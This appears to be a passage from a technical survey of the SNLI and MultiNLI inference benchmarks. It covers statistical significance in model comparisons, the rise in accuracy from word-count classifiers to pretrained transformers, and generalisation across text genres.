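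The effect of a whole field reusing one test set is harder to measure. Each published result can guide the next researcher's choices, so a community may gradually fit its models to the test set even if no single team misbehaves. Studies of other benchmarks have found little sign of this. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports none on SQuAD, a heavily used question-answering test, and cites similar results for image recognition and Kaggle competitions. One explanation, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a new one reveals little more about the test set.

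SNLI may be less protected than some of these benchmarks against overfitting through test-set reuse, because it has only three possible labels. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites work showing that a large number of labels makes such overfitting much harder. The direct check would be to collect a new test set by the original procedure and score the old models on it, as other researchers did for image recognition.

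### The margin of error on one score

Even a model that nobody tuned on the test pairs would get a slightly different score on another 9,824 pairs of the same kind. If its accuracy on all such pairs is *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* of them is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy, *p*. At 90% accuracy on SNLI's test set, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/9,824) ≈ 0.0030, so the 95% interval is about 0.6 points either way. For a model at 72% on the 2,000 test pairs of one MultiNLI genre, it is about 2 points either way.

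That is wide enough to cover most differences between genres. Nangia and colleagues list test scores by genre for a simple baseline, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions). The scores run from 66.4% on the charity letters to 68.5% on the 9/11 report, all within about a point of the model's overall 67.4%. These differences are too small to conclude that letters are harder than government reports.

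Scores on smaller subsets are less certain. Nangia and colleagues tagged 1,000 development pairs by the kind of language they contain. Every system they list correctly labelled all the matched pairs that contain a conditional. These make up 5% of the matched pairs in the sample, or about 25 pairs if half the sample was matched. A model that gets 25 out of 25 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 86%.

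The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true. Several pairs share each caption, so if a model misinterprets a caption, it may get all of those pairs wrong. The true margins are probably a little wider than the formula gives.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Two models usually face the same test pairs, and many of those pairs are easy for both or hard for both. A comparison can therefore ignore the pairs that both get right or both get wrong, and look only at the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test does this. Let *b* be the number of pairs that only the first model gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each of these *b* + *c* pairs is like a coin toss, and the difference *b* − *c* has a standard deviation of about √(*b* + *c*). The test statistic is

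*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally accurate. By convention, researchers call such a result significant.

The three highest scores in the Stanford table are 93.1%, 92.3% and 92.1%. The table doesn't show how often these models differ in which pairs they get right, so suppose that each comparison has 400 such pairs:

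| Scores | Gap in pairs | Only the better model right | Only the other model right | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.1% and 92.3% | 79 | about 240 | about 160 | 3.9 |
| 92.3% and 92.1% | 20 | 210 | 190 | 1.0 |

Two equally accurate models would show a gap of 79 or more pairs in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons, and a gap of 20 or more in about one in three.

The figure of 400 is an assumption, and one can check it against models on GLUE. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, compared the answers of ten strong models and fitted a formula for how often two of them agree:

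agreement ≈ 0.414 + 0.582 × (lower accuracy) − 0.466 × (difference in accuracy).

For models with 93.1% and 92.3% accuracy, this gives about 95% agreement, so they would answer roughly 500 SNLI pairs differently. Both models would be wrong on some of those, and McNemar's test ignores such pairs, so 400 is a reasonable estimate of the number that exactly one model gets right.

Neither conclusion depends much on how many pairs the models differ on. The two best models could differ on at most about 1,430 pairs, if they never missed the same one, and even then *z* would be about 2.1. For the gap of 20 to be significant, the models could differ on only about 100 pairs, or 1% of the test set. Models from different teams are very unlikely to differ on so few, since two copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained in the same way gave different labels to 6.9% of MultiNLI's development pairs.

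A test set can also be too small to detect a real improvement. The best MultiNLI model of May 2020 scored 91.6% on the matched set. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would have to beat it by about 0.7 points, on either half of the test data, for McNemar's test to detect the difference 80% of the time. Papers that claimed a new record had reported average gains of 1.0 points on the matched set and 1.3 on the mismatched set, but often over much weaker models. By May 2020 the top two models were 0.2 points apart on one set and 0.3 on the other.

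Most of the papers that Card and colleagues surveyed gave no significance test on the test set. From the reported scores and the expected agreement between models, Card and colleagues estimated that about half of 57 claimed improvements across GLUE would have been statistically significant. Fine comparisons had become difficult on SNLI even earlier. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus*, Williams and colleagues gave this as a reason for building MultiNLI, since the best SNLI model was already within a few points of human accuracy.

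### Training the same model twice

McNemar's test compares two trained networks. Papers usually make the broader claim that one way of building or training a network is better than another, but the same method produces a different network each time. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 BERT models from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label. The models' scores spanned 1.2 points. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526, so the outcome on the other 2,763 depended on the run.

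Repeating the pretraining adds more variation. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), two BERT models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of MultiNLI labels after separate training on the benchmark, but two from different pretraining runs agreed on 90.1%.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a spread of 1.2 points over 100 runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. If the top SNLI models vary as much as BERT did on MultiNLI, a gap of 0.8 points is larger than chance variation in training would usually produce, but a gap of 0.2 points could easily reverse if both teams retrained their models.

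Researchers can account for random variation in training by training each model several times and reporting the average and the spread. Feng and Bikakis train each network with three random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. They select versions on separate pairs, which for MultiNLI come from the training data, so the official development sets don't affect the choice. For each seed they run McNemar's test on four evaluation sets, with a stricter threshold to allow for running four tests. They also compute intervals by randomly resampling both the seeds and the test pairs 10,000 times. These intervals reflect variation from both training and the choice of test pairs, although three seeds give only a rough idea of the variation in training.

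In one experiment, doubling a system's training data from 30,000 to 60,000 pairs raised its average accuracy on MultiNLI's matched development set by 0.96 points. But the gain varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 1.65 points, so a comparison using only one seed could easily have shown a loss.

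## Accuracy by type of model, from word counts to fine-tuned transformers

The best published accuracy on SNLI rose from 78.2% in 2015 to 94.7% in 2024. On MultiNLI, the strongest of the three original baselines scored about 72% in 2017, and later models passed 92%. Four kinds of model produced these scores: classifiers that count words, encoders that turn each sentence into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), networks that compare the two sentences word by word, and transformers first trained on large amounts of other text. One SNLI pair shows how they differ. It has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", and the gold label entailment.

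### Counting words and word pairs

Bowman and colleagues first tested some older textual entailment systems on SNLI. They merged contradiction and neutral into a single label, "not entailment", so a program that always gives that answer would score 66%. A program that counts the words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other scored 71.9%. A trained classifier scored 72.2%, or 75.0% with the help of WordNet and VerbOcean, two databases of relations between words.

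They then built their own classifier for all three labels. It describes each pair by six types of feature:

| Feature | Value for the soccer pair |
|---|---|
| BLEU, a translation score based on how many of the hypothesis's sequences of one to four words also occur in the premise | "playing" and "a" occur in both, but no longer sequence does |
| Difference in length | the hypothesis is one word shorter |
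| Number and percentage of shared words | two of the hypothesis's six words |
| Each word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis | "men", "a sport" and so on |
| Each pair of words, one from each sentence, with the same part of speech | "males" with "men", "soccer" with "sport" |
| Each pair of two-word sequences whose second words have the same part of speech | "multiple males" with "some men" |

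The classifier has a weight for every combination of feature and label. For a new sentence pair, it adds up each label's weights for the features present and picks the label with the highest total.

The first three features, which ignore what the words are, give 50.4% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Adding the next two raises accuracy to 71.6%, and adding the pairs of two-word sequences raises it to 78.2%. Bowman and colleagues suggest that these pairs help the classifier handle explicit negation and adjectives, since "no dog" and "brown dog" are both two-word sequences.

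With only 100 training pairs, the full classifier was already more accurate than the version without word features. Two of its strongest weights at that stage linked "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis, and "a banana" to "person eating", as signs of entailment. These are reasonable guesses about captions, because most of the photographed scenes are outdoors and people in photos with bananas are often eating them. But neither inference is valid in general, and the classifier doesn't represent whole sentences or who does what in them, so a model can reach 78.2% accuracy on SNLI without representing sentence meaning.

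The classifier labels 99.7% of its training pairs correctly, more than 21 points above its test accuracy. This suggests that many of its weights fit individual pairs rather than patterns that hold for new ones.

### One vector for each sentence

A sentence encoder starts with word vectors. Bowman and colleagues used GloVe, a published set in which each word has 300 numbers and words that occur in similar contexts have similar numbers. Their networks reduced each word's vector to 100 numbers, then combined the vectors into 100 numbers per sentence in one of three ways. The simplest adds up the word vectors, so word order has no effect. A plain recurrent network reads the sentence from left to right and updates its memory at each word. An LSTM does the same but has extra components for keeping information over long stretches.

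The network encodes the soccer premise and the hypothesis as separate vectors, joins them end to end, and passes the result through three more layers, which output a probability for each label. Bowman and colleagues chose this design to test how well the vectors capture meaning, and accepted that models that compare the sentences directly might score higher.

The sum of word vectors scored 75.3%, the plain recurrent network 72.2% and the LSTM 77.6%, 0.6 points behind the word-counting classifier. This difference is too small to rank the LSTM and the classifier, since the LSTM's accuracy varied by up to 0.5 points between checks near the end of training. However, the LSTM's accuracy rose faster than the classifier's as Bowman and colleagues added data, and they took this as a hint that it would be more accurate than the classifier on a larger data set.

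All the models made some of the same mistakes. One premise describes a man with padded arm protection being bitten by a German shepherd, and every model judged that "A man bit a dog" follows from it. Every model also judged that a girl who throws sand toward the ocean "can't stand the ocean", presumably because throwing things is associated with dislike. Other errors came from missing knowledge. Both the LSTM and the word-counting classifier answered "neutral" for a premise in which a race car driver leaps from a burning car and a hypothesis in which the driver escapes danger. Bowman and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate types of error, so the examples don't show how common each type is.

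Later encoders gave the final classifier more help. If **u** is the vector for the premise and **v** the vector for the hypothesis, the classifier of Williams and colleagues receives

[**u**; **v**; **u** − **v**; **u** ∗ **v**],

where the semicolons mean that the lists are joined end to end and ∗ multiplies them number by number. The difference is close to zero wherever the two vectors agree. The product is positive where both numbers have the same sign and negative where they have opposite signs. Because **u** − **v** changes sign if the sentences swap places, the classifier can learn that soccer implies sport but sport doesn't imply soccer.

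With this arrangement and vectors of 300 numbers, a model that only adds up word vectors, known as CBOW (continuous bag of words), reached 80.6% on SNLI, compared with 75.3% for the smaller version from 2015. A BiLSTM, which takes word order into account, reached 81.5%. On MultiNLI's matched test set, CBOW scored 64.8% and the BiLSTM 66.9% when trained on MultiNLI alone. Reading the words in order therefore added about one point on SNLI and two on MultiNLI.

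The Stanford NLP Group lists about two dozen later encoders, and their scores climb steadily. In 2016, an LSTM that represents each sentence with 300 numbers reached 80.6%. In 2017, a BiLSTM with 4,096 numbers per sentence reached 84.5% using max pooling, which keeps the largest value any word produces at each position in the vector. The highest encoder score, 87.4%, came in 2018 from a model with self-attention, which weights the words within one sentence by their importance. Size alone doesn't explain the progress, since the 87.4% model has 7 million weights, not counting its word vectors, while a BiLSTM with 65 million reached 86.6% in the same year.

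### Comparing the sentences word by word

An encoder has to compress the soccer premise into one vector without access to the hypothesis, so the vector must hold whatever a hypothesis might mention, such as the sport, the number of players, and their sex. Cross-sentence attention removes this constraint by keeping a vector for every word and matching the words of one sentence with those of the other. The earliest such model in the Stanford table, from 2015, scored 83.5% with 250,000 weights, while the first LSTM encoder, from the same year, scored 77.6% with 220,000.

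The decomposable attention model, which Ankur Parikh and three colleagues published in 2016, is the simplest to follow. It works in three steps:

1. Align. A small network *F* transforms each word vector. For word *i* of the hypothesis and word *j* of the premise, with vectors **b**ᵢ and **a**ⱼ, the model computes a similarity *e*ᵢⱼ = *F*(**b**ᵢ) · *F*(**a**ⱼ). It then builds a blend of the premise's words for each hypothesis word, in which word *j* has the share exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ). It does the same in the other direction.
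2. Compare. A second network looks at each word together with its blend and produces a vector that records how they relate.
3. Aggregate. The model adds up the comparison vectors for each sentence, and a third network turns the two sums into a label.

Suppose that "sport" in the hypothesis has a similarity of 3 with "soccer", 2 with "game" and 0 with the other five words of the premise. The exponentials are about 20.1 for "soccer", 7.4 for "game" and 1 for each of the other words, which add up to 32.5. The blend for "sport" is 62% "soccer", 23% "game" and 3% of each remaining word. In the second step, the model compares "sport" with this blend, and its closeness to "soccer" is good evidence for entailment. The model would similarly match "men" with "males".

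This model scored 86.3% on SNLI with only 380,000 weights, nearly nine points above the first LSTM. It has no information about word order, so it must give the same answer for "A man bit a dog" as for "A dog bit a man". A second version adds some word-order information by letting the words within each sentence attend to each other, partly according to their distance apart. It scored 86.8%, only half a point higher. Most SNLI pairs evidently don't require a model to work out who does what to whom.

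The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) adds word order to this approach. A BiLSTM processes each sentence, so that each word's vector reflects the words around it. The model then aligns the sentences as above. For each word, it joins the word's vector, the blend from the other sentence, their difference and their product. A second BiLSTM processes these comparisons in sentence order, and the classifier receives the average and the maximum of its outputs.

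*First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) lists ESIM at 88.0% on SNLI, while Williams and colleagues got 86.7% from their own implementation. On MultiNLI, ESIM reached 72.3% on the matched test set, more than five points above the BiLSTM. Its advantage was larger on long sentences. On development pairs with sentences of more than 20 words, ESIM scored about 76%, the BiLSTM 67% and CBOW 65%. This fits the idea that a single vector has trouble representing a long sentence, though such pairs make up only 5% of the set.

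Some SNLI results allow a cleaner comparison, because the developers reported a version of the same model without attention between the sentences:

| Model | SNLI accuracy without cross-sentence attention | With it |
|---|---|---|
| NSE (2016) | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| CAFE (2018) | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Densely-Connected Recurrent and Co-Attentive Network (2018) | 86.5% | 88.9% |

In these models, attention between the sentences adds one to three points of accuracy. It added about six in 2015, when encoders were weak, but by 2018 the best encoder was only 1.5 points behind the best single attention model. The gain may also come from aligning related words better rather than representing meaning better, which is why Nangia and colleagues excluded attention models from their contest.

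Averaging the predictions of several trained copies of a model, together called an ensemble, raised accuracy a little further. The gain was from 88.9% to 90.1% for the model in the last row, and between 0.5 and 1.3 points for the eight other models that the Stanford table lists both singly and as an ensemble. An ensemble cancels out some of the random variation between training runs, so these gains involve no new way of handling sentences.

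### Transformers that first learn from other text

A transformer is a network of attention layers, each of which replaces every word's vector with a weighted blend of the vectors of other words. The network computes the weights much as in the alignment step above. To label the soccer pair, a fine-tuned transformer takes both sentences as one string with a marker between them. The vector for "sport" can therefore include information from "soccer" in every layer, whereas ESIM aligns the sentences only once. A small classifier then takes the final vector at a fixed position and outputs the three probabilities.

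Unlike the other models, these train on large amounts of ordinary text, which itself supplies the right answers, before they process any labelled pairs. GPT, released by OpenAI in 2018, learned to predict the next word. BERT, released by Google later that year, learned to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides and to judge whether one sentence follows another in a document. The developers then fine-tuned the whole network on SNLI or MultiNLI, adjusting all its weights a little so that it predicts the labels.

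GPT reached 89.9% on SNLI, one point above the best earlier single model and slightly below the best ensemble. The difference was much larger on MultiNLI, where GPT scored 82.1% on the matched test set, according to the project page of Williams and colleagues, against 72.4% for ESIM. This gap overstates what pretraining added, because other models without pretraining did better than ESIM. A sentence encoder in the 2017 contest reached 74.5%, as Nangia and colleagues report, and the strongest attention models of 2018 came closer to GPT.

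Earlier attempts to use outside text had gained less:

- In 2015, an encoder pretrained with a method called skip-thoughts, which learns to predict the neighbouring sentences in a text, scored 81.4% on SNLI.
- Adding ELMo, a set of word vectors produced by a network trained to predict words in context, took ESIM from 88.0% to 88.7%.
- GenSen, a sentence encoder that learned from several language tasks at once, reached 71.4% on MultiNLI's matched set.

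Pretraining with ELMo or skip-thoughts gave a better start to networks that otherwise had to learn from the labelled pairs. With GPT, nearly the whole network that reads the two sentences was pretrained. That may be why its advantage was larger, but GPT was also much bigger than these models, with 85 million weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

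GPT also matched 96.6% of SNLI's training labels. That is suspiciously high, because nearly all these labels come from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and a majority vote matches the writer's label only about 93% of the time. GPT probably memorised some of the disputed pairs, or learned to predict the writer's label even where other readers disagreed.

The next few years brought larger models and more pretraining. Banerjee and colleagues list SNLI scores of 90.1% for BERT-large, 91.6% for XLNet, 91.7% for RoBERTa, 91.8% for ALBERT and 91.9% for DeBERTaV3. The five scores span 1.8 points, and some differ by only 0.1 points, well within the variation between training runs.

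EFL (Entailment as Few-shot Learner) made a larger gain in 2021. It starts from RoBERTa but adds a label to the hypothesis and asks the model whether the result is true or false. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, the premise says that a yellow bulldozer moves dirt in a rocky field, and the hypothesis becomes "It is raining. This is neutral." The right answer is "true". To get an ordinary three-way label, one can try all three labels and take the one the model rates most likely to be true. EFL reached 93.1% on SNLI, 1.4 points above RoBERTa's ordinary score. Scores on the true-or-false questions would not be comparable with older results, because a model that picks the wrong label for 9% of pairs gets only two of the three questions about each of those pairs wrong, and so answers 94% of all the questions correctly.

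The highest SNLI score, 94.7%, belongs to UnitedSynT5, which Banerjee and colleagues built on EFL's idea. They thought that the limited variety of SNLI's pairs was holding scores back, so they had a language model write more:

1. They split the training data into 521,898 pairs that supply premises and 27,469 that serve as examples.
2. For each premise, the language model, FLAN-T5 XL, received two random examples and wrote a new hypothesis.
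3. They kept a new pair only if its label matched the prediction of the best existing model and the pair was not already in SNLI.
4. They put the surviving pairs into EFL's format and trained another network, GTR-T5-XL, on them together with SNLI's human-labelled pairs.

Some details of the method limit what a model could learn from the extra pairs. The instructions to the generator defined a neutral hypothesis as one "unrelated to the premise", while SNLI's workers had to write something that might be true. For example, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral for a caption about two dogs running through a field, but it is related to the caption. The filter also removed every new pair on which the existing model disagreed with the intended label, including any that the model got wrong and could have learned from. UnitedSynT5 also has 3 billion weights, about eight times as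 many as EFL's 355 million, so the 1.6-point difference between them may be due as much to size as to the new pairs. The same method reached 92.6% on MultiNLI.

### The two series together, and what drove the jumps

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) collects the MultiNLI scores of the main fine-tuned transformers. It gives one figure per model without saying which half of the test data it comes from, but this matters little because scores on the two halves differ by less than one point for the fine-tuned transformers in *Natural language inference*, NLP-progress' public list of records. The paper lists RoBERTa at 90.2% and NLP-progress lists it at 90.8%, probably because the first is the score of a single network on development pairs and the second that of an ensemble on test pairs. The MultiNLI scores below for CBOW, the BiLSTM and ESIM come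 from models trained on a mix of MultiNLI and SNLI. A dash marks a score that none of these sources lists.

| Model | Year | How it handles the pair | SNLI | MultiNLI (matched where stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and overlap features only | 2015 | counts | 50.4% | – |
| Word and word-pair features | 2015 | counts | 78.2% | – |
| LSTM | 2015 | one vector per sentence | 77.6% | – |
| Decomposable attention | 2016 | compares words | 86.3% | – |
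| CBOW | 2017 | one vector per sentence | 80.6% | 65.2% |
| BiLSTM | 2017 | one vector per sentence | 81.5% | 67.5% |
| ESIM | 2017 | compares words | 88.0% | 72.4% |
| Best sentence encoder | 2018 | one vector per sentence | 87.4% | – |
| GPT | 2018 | pretrained transformer | 89.9% | 82.1% |
| BERT (large) | 2018 | pretrained transformer | 90.1% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 2019 | pretrained transformer | 91.7% | 90.2% |
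| T5 | 2019 | pretrained transformer | – | 92.2% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 2021 | pretrained transformer | 91.9% (version 3) | 91.1% |
| EFL | 2021 | pretrained transformer | 93.1% | – |
| UnitedSynT5 | 2024 | pretrained transformer | 94.7% | 92.6% |

Unlike the other transformers, T5 writes the label out as a word instead of choosing it with a separate classifier. Its 92.2% accuracy is higher than the 91.6% that Card and colleagues took as the record in May 2020, so surveys don't always count the same results.

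On SNLI, most of the gain in accuracy came from better network designs. Between 2015 and 2018, single models without pretrained layers went from 77.6% to 88.9% on an unchanged set of 550,000 training pairs. Nearly all of them used outside text through published word vectors such as GloVe, but so did the LSTM that scored 77.6%. Pretrained transformers added another three points by 2021, and EFL and UnitedSynT5 added almost three more.

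On MultiNLI, better designs raised accuracy from 65.2% to 72.4% across the three baselines of Williams and colleagues, and the pretrained transformers then added 20 points. Pretraining probably helped less on SNLI because its captions use a fairly small range of everyday language, much of which its 550,000 pairs cover. MultiNLI's premises come from government reports, phone calls, magazine articles and fiction, so they contain many words and constructions that are rare or missing in the training pairs but that a model can learn from general text. SNLI also had less room for improvement, since its best single model was already at 88.9% and individual annotators match the gold label only 89% of the time.

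The amount of labelled data mattered most at the start, since the collections before SNLI were too small for neural networks. Bowman and colleagues found that both the LSTM and the word-counting classifier were still improving as the training set reached its full size. But more labelled data doesn't help much if it is of the wrong kind. Williams and colleagues added a random 15% of SNLI's training pairs, about 80,000, to MultiNLI in each pass through the data. ESIM's accuracy on the matched test set rose only from 72.3% to 72.4%, and the BiLSTM's from 66.9% to 67.5%.

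The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa isolates the effect of pretraining better than any other in the table. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it longer, on more text and with larger batches, and dropped the task of judging whether one sentence follows another. With the same MultiNLI training pairs, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.2%, which removed about a quarter of the errors. Model size also helps. The large version of BERT is 2.1 points more accurate on MultiNLI than the base version (84.6%), and for DeBERTa the difference is 2.3 points.

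So the rise on MultiNLI from 72% to 92% is very little evidence of what MultiNLI taught the models. Its training pairs haven't changed since 2017, and the improvement came from text unrelated to the benchmark. The test pairs can still measure a real ability, whatever source a model acquired it from. For example, Bowman and colleagues saw that their models missed the relation between "beach" and "surf", even though the words often occurred together in the training pairs. A network that learns from general text that surfers go to the beach has fixed that gap.

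The success of pretrained models weakens one of the original reasons for building SNLI. Bowman and colleagues hoped that training for inference would give networks rich, general representations of meaning, but the models with the highest scores got most of their representations from pretraining on other text. Fine-tuning then taught them to turn these into three labels. Pretraining also makes the table a poor guide to which design is best, since a model can rank higher because its developers had more text or computing power.

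### Compact models in 2026

By 2026, developers of large language models rarely reported MultiNLI scores. Dikaios and colleagues point out that these developers had moved on to broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fine-tuned models remain in use as smaller and cheaper tools, and a recent result shows that they need little labelled data.

Feng and Bikakis fine-tuned MiniLM on 30,000 training pairs from each data set, about 5% of SNLI and 8% of MultiNLI. MiniLM is a transformer with 33 million weights that its developers compressed from a larger pretrained one. Averaged over three training runs, it scored 85.2% on SNLI's test set and 79.1% on MultiNLI's matched development set. Each run on MultiNLI took about nine minutes.

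The comparison with ESIM is instructive because ESIM had all the training pairs and no pretrained layers:

| Model | Training pairs | SNLI test | MultiNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM, as Williams and colleagues ran it | all 550,000 (SNLI) or 393,000 (MultiNLI) | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| MiniLM, fine-tuned by Feng and Bikakis | 30,000 from each | 85.2% | 79.1% |

On SNLI, half a million extra labelled pairs roughly made up for the lack of pretraining. On MultiNLI they fell far short, and MiniLM, a small pretrained network, scored almost seven points higher than ESIM with a thirteenth of the data. The MultiNLI scores come from different sets of pairs, ESIM's from the hidden test set and MiniLM's from the public development set, but both sets cover the same genres, and switching between them would normally change a score by far less than seven points.

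On SNLI, MiniLM correctly labelled 88.9% of the contradictions and 87.7% of the entailments, but only 78.9% of the neutral pairs. On MultiNLI, its accuracy on each of the three classes was between 77% and 82%.

Feng and Bikakis trained MiniLM on whole sentences mainly for comparison with a system that turns sentences into logical formulas made of short statements, so that people can inspect its reasoning. The system uses MiniLM only to decide which statements in the premise imply or rule out statements in the hypothesis, and a logic program then derives the label. The system scored 78.2% on SNLI, the same as the word-counting classifier of 2015, and 61.4% on MultiNLI's matched development set, below the model that sums word vectors. Many of its errors seem to come from translating sentences into formulas. In a sample of 500 errors on the matched pairs, 87% involved formulas that had lost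 or distorted part of the meaning. In one pair, a credit union pays nine percent interest in the premise and one hundred percent in the hypothesis. The system reduced both figures to "percentage entity interest", treated them as the same statement and labeled the pair "entailment".

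## Matched, mismatched and outside test data

Williams and colleagues kept five genres out of MultiNLI's training data to test whether models had learned to understand sentences in a way that carries over to other text. A model that had only learned the style of its training genres should do worse on the mismatched test set, which comes from the held-out genres, than on the matched set, while one that understood English should do about equally well on both. Part of their motive came from image recognition, where networks could already extract useful features from new kinds of picture with little or no retraining. In language, nearly all the successes had involved test data that closely resembled the training data.

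Nearly every model does about equally well on both:

| Model | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 65.2% | 64.6% | 0.6 |
| BiLSTM | 67.5% | 67.1% | 0.4 |
| ESIM | 72.4% | 71.9% | 0.5 |
| Best single model in the 2017 contest | 74.5% | 73.5% | 1.0 |
| Best ensemble in the 2017 contest | 74.9% | 74.9% | 0.0 |
| GPT | 82.1% | 81.4% | 0.7 |
| BERT (large) | 86.7% | 86.4% | 0.3 |
| XLNet | 89.6% | 89.4% | 0.2 |
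| RoBERTa (large) | 90.8% | 90.6% | 0.2 |

The last three rows come from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which reports these models' scores on the development pairs. The other scores are for the hidden test pairs, although the contest used only three quarters of them. All the models except GPT and the ensemble were also trained on SNLI, and XLNet was trained on two more data sets.

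The contest's ban on cross-sentence attention didn't cause the result, because ESIM uses such attention and its gap is just as small.

None of these gaps is distinguishable from zero. With about 9,800 pairs in each half, sampling error can produce gaps of up to about 1.3 points for a model at 72% and 0.8 points for a model at 90%. The direction of the gap also varies. Nangia and colleagues list eight systems for the contest, including the BiLSTM baseline, and five of them did slightly better on the unfamiliar genres. The baseline was 0.6 points better on those genres in the contest but 0.4 points worse when Williams and colleagues scored all the test pairs.

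Williams and colleagues expected the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy to become more noticeable once models fitted the training genres better, and Nangia and colleagues thought that a disparity might appear. Accuracy has since risen by nearly 20 points, and no such disparity has appeared. However, most of that rise came from pretraining on general text, including large amounts of fiction, journalism and correspondence, which made mismatched genres such as fundraising letters less unfamiliar. The prediction concerned models that learn mainly from MultiNLI's training pairs, and after 2018 there were few such models to test it on.

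### Differences between genres

A single model's accuracy varies much more between genres than between the matched and mismatched halves of the test data. The table gives the scores of ESIM and CBOW, each trained on MultiNLI alone, and how often individual annotators agreed with the gold label.

| Genre | In training data? | ESIM | CBOW | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | yes | 74.8% | 67.5% | 87.4% |
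| Travel | yes | 73.7% | 64.6% | 89.9% |
| Fiction | yes | 73.0% | 67.5% | 89.4% |
| Telephone | yes | 72.2% | 63.7% | 88.3% |
| Slate | yes | 67.9% | 60.6% | 87.1% |
| Letters | no | 74.7% | 68.3% | 90.1% |
| 9/11 | no | 71.9% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Verbatim | no | 71.9% | 62.7% | 87.3% |
| OUP | no | 71.7% | 62.8% | 88.1% |
| Face-to-face | no | 71.2% | 66.3% | 89.5% |

ESIM's scores on the matched genres span 6.9 points, but its matched and mismatched averages differ by only 0.2. Its training data included more than 77,000 pairs from *Slate* and none from the letters genre, yet it scores almost seven points higher on the letters. Each genre score has a margin of error of about two points either way, too small to explain that difference.

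The small gap between matched and mismatched accuracy may understate the effect of unfamiliar genres, because some genres are harder than others whatever the training data. Annotators agreed slightly more often on the mismatched genres (89.0% against 88.4% on average), so that half may be a little easier. They agreed least on *Slate*, a matched genre that covers an unusually wide range of topics. Without it, ESIM would average 73.4% on the matched genres against 72.3% on the mismatched ones.

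Difficulty also depends on the model, since *Slate* was one of the BiLSTM's best genres.

A cleaner comparison keeps the test genre fixed and changes the training genre. Williams and colleagues trained a separate CBOW model on each training genre and another on SNLI's captions. On each training genre, the model trained on that genre scored highest, and the caption model scored lowest on every genre. Training on a similar genre also helped. The model trained on phone calls was the best on face-to-face conversations, at 63%, nearly a point higher than its score on phone calls. The model trained on *Slate* was the best on the 9/11 report and on *Verbatim*, perhaps because the magazine's variety helped it learn more broadly.

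A model trained on one genre loses accuracy on unfamiliar text, but a model trained on five genres loses almost none. Some of the mismatched genres resemble genres in the training data. Conversations are similar to phone calls, and short articles on language are similar to magazine articles.

### Two explanations for the small gap

Nangia and colleagues concluded that the contest systems had probably learned reasonably general ways of representing meaning. They then tested whether the systems' sentence vectors depended on genre. They picked 1,000 random sentences from the matched test set and, for each, found the other sentence in the set with the most similar vector. The two sentences came from the same genre 55% to 74% of the time, depending on the system, and the more accurate systems tended to have higher rates. Random matching would give about 20%, since the set has five genres of equal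 size.

The vectors therefore still carry information about genre, but the test overstates how much. Workers wrote hypotheses for every premise, and these count as the same genre as the premise. Nangia and colleagues noticed that the nearest sentence was often one of these hypotheses. A vector can also record genre without the classifier relying on it, so the result isn't evidence for or against general understanding.

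The rival explanation is that the matched and mismatched halves have similar hypotheses, even though their premises come from different sources. The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for both halves, using almost the same instructions. Among the unfamiliar genres, only the letters and the 9/11 report had instructions that no training genre shared. Any habit that the instructions encouraged, such as writing a contradiction by adding "not", would be equally common in both halves, so a model that had learned to recognize such habits would score as well on unfamiliar genres as on familiar ones.

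Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on SNLI and MultiNLI with the premises removed. It scored 62.0% on both the matched and the mismatched development pairs, though it couldn't have been judging whether one sentence follows from another. We should therefore expect a small gap between the two scores from a model that understands sentences and also from one that exploits the workers' habits.

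The two explanations can both be partly true. RoBERTa is almost 29 points more accurate with both sentences than with only the hypothesis, and this gain carries over to the mismatched genres. The model therefore uses the premise in a way that transfers, which may be understanding or a cruder comparison of the two sentences. Distinguishing between these requires test pairs that other people wrote under different instructions.

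### Moving between SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

SNLI is the most natural outside test for a model trained on MultiNLI, because the two datasets use the same procedure and labels but different workers and kinds of text. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM scores 86.7% on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI, but only 60.7% after training on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI-trained model did almost as well on MultiNLI's unfamiliar genres as on its familiar ones. Adding some SNLI pairs to the MultiNLI training data raised ESIM's SNLI score to 79.7%.

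Captions are simple sentences, so the drop in accuracy can't come from harder language. It may come from a lack of captions in the training data, or from the model learning writing habits of MultiNLI's workers that SNLI's workers didn't share. These tests can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both the text and the writers changed.

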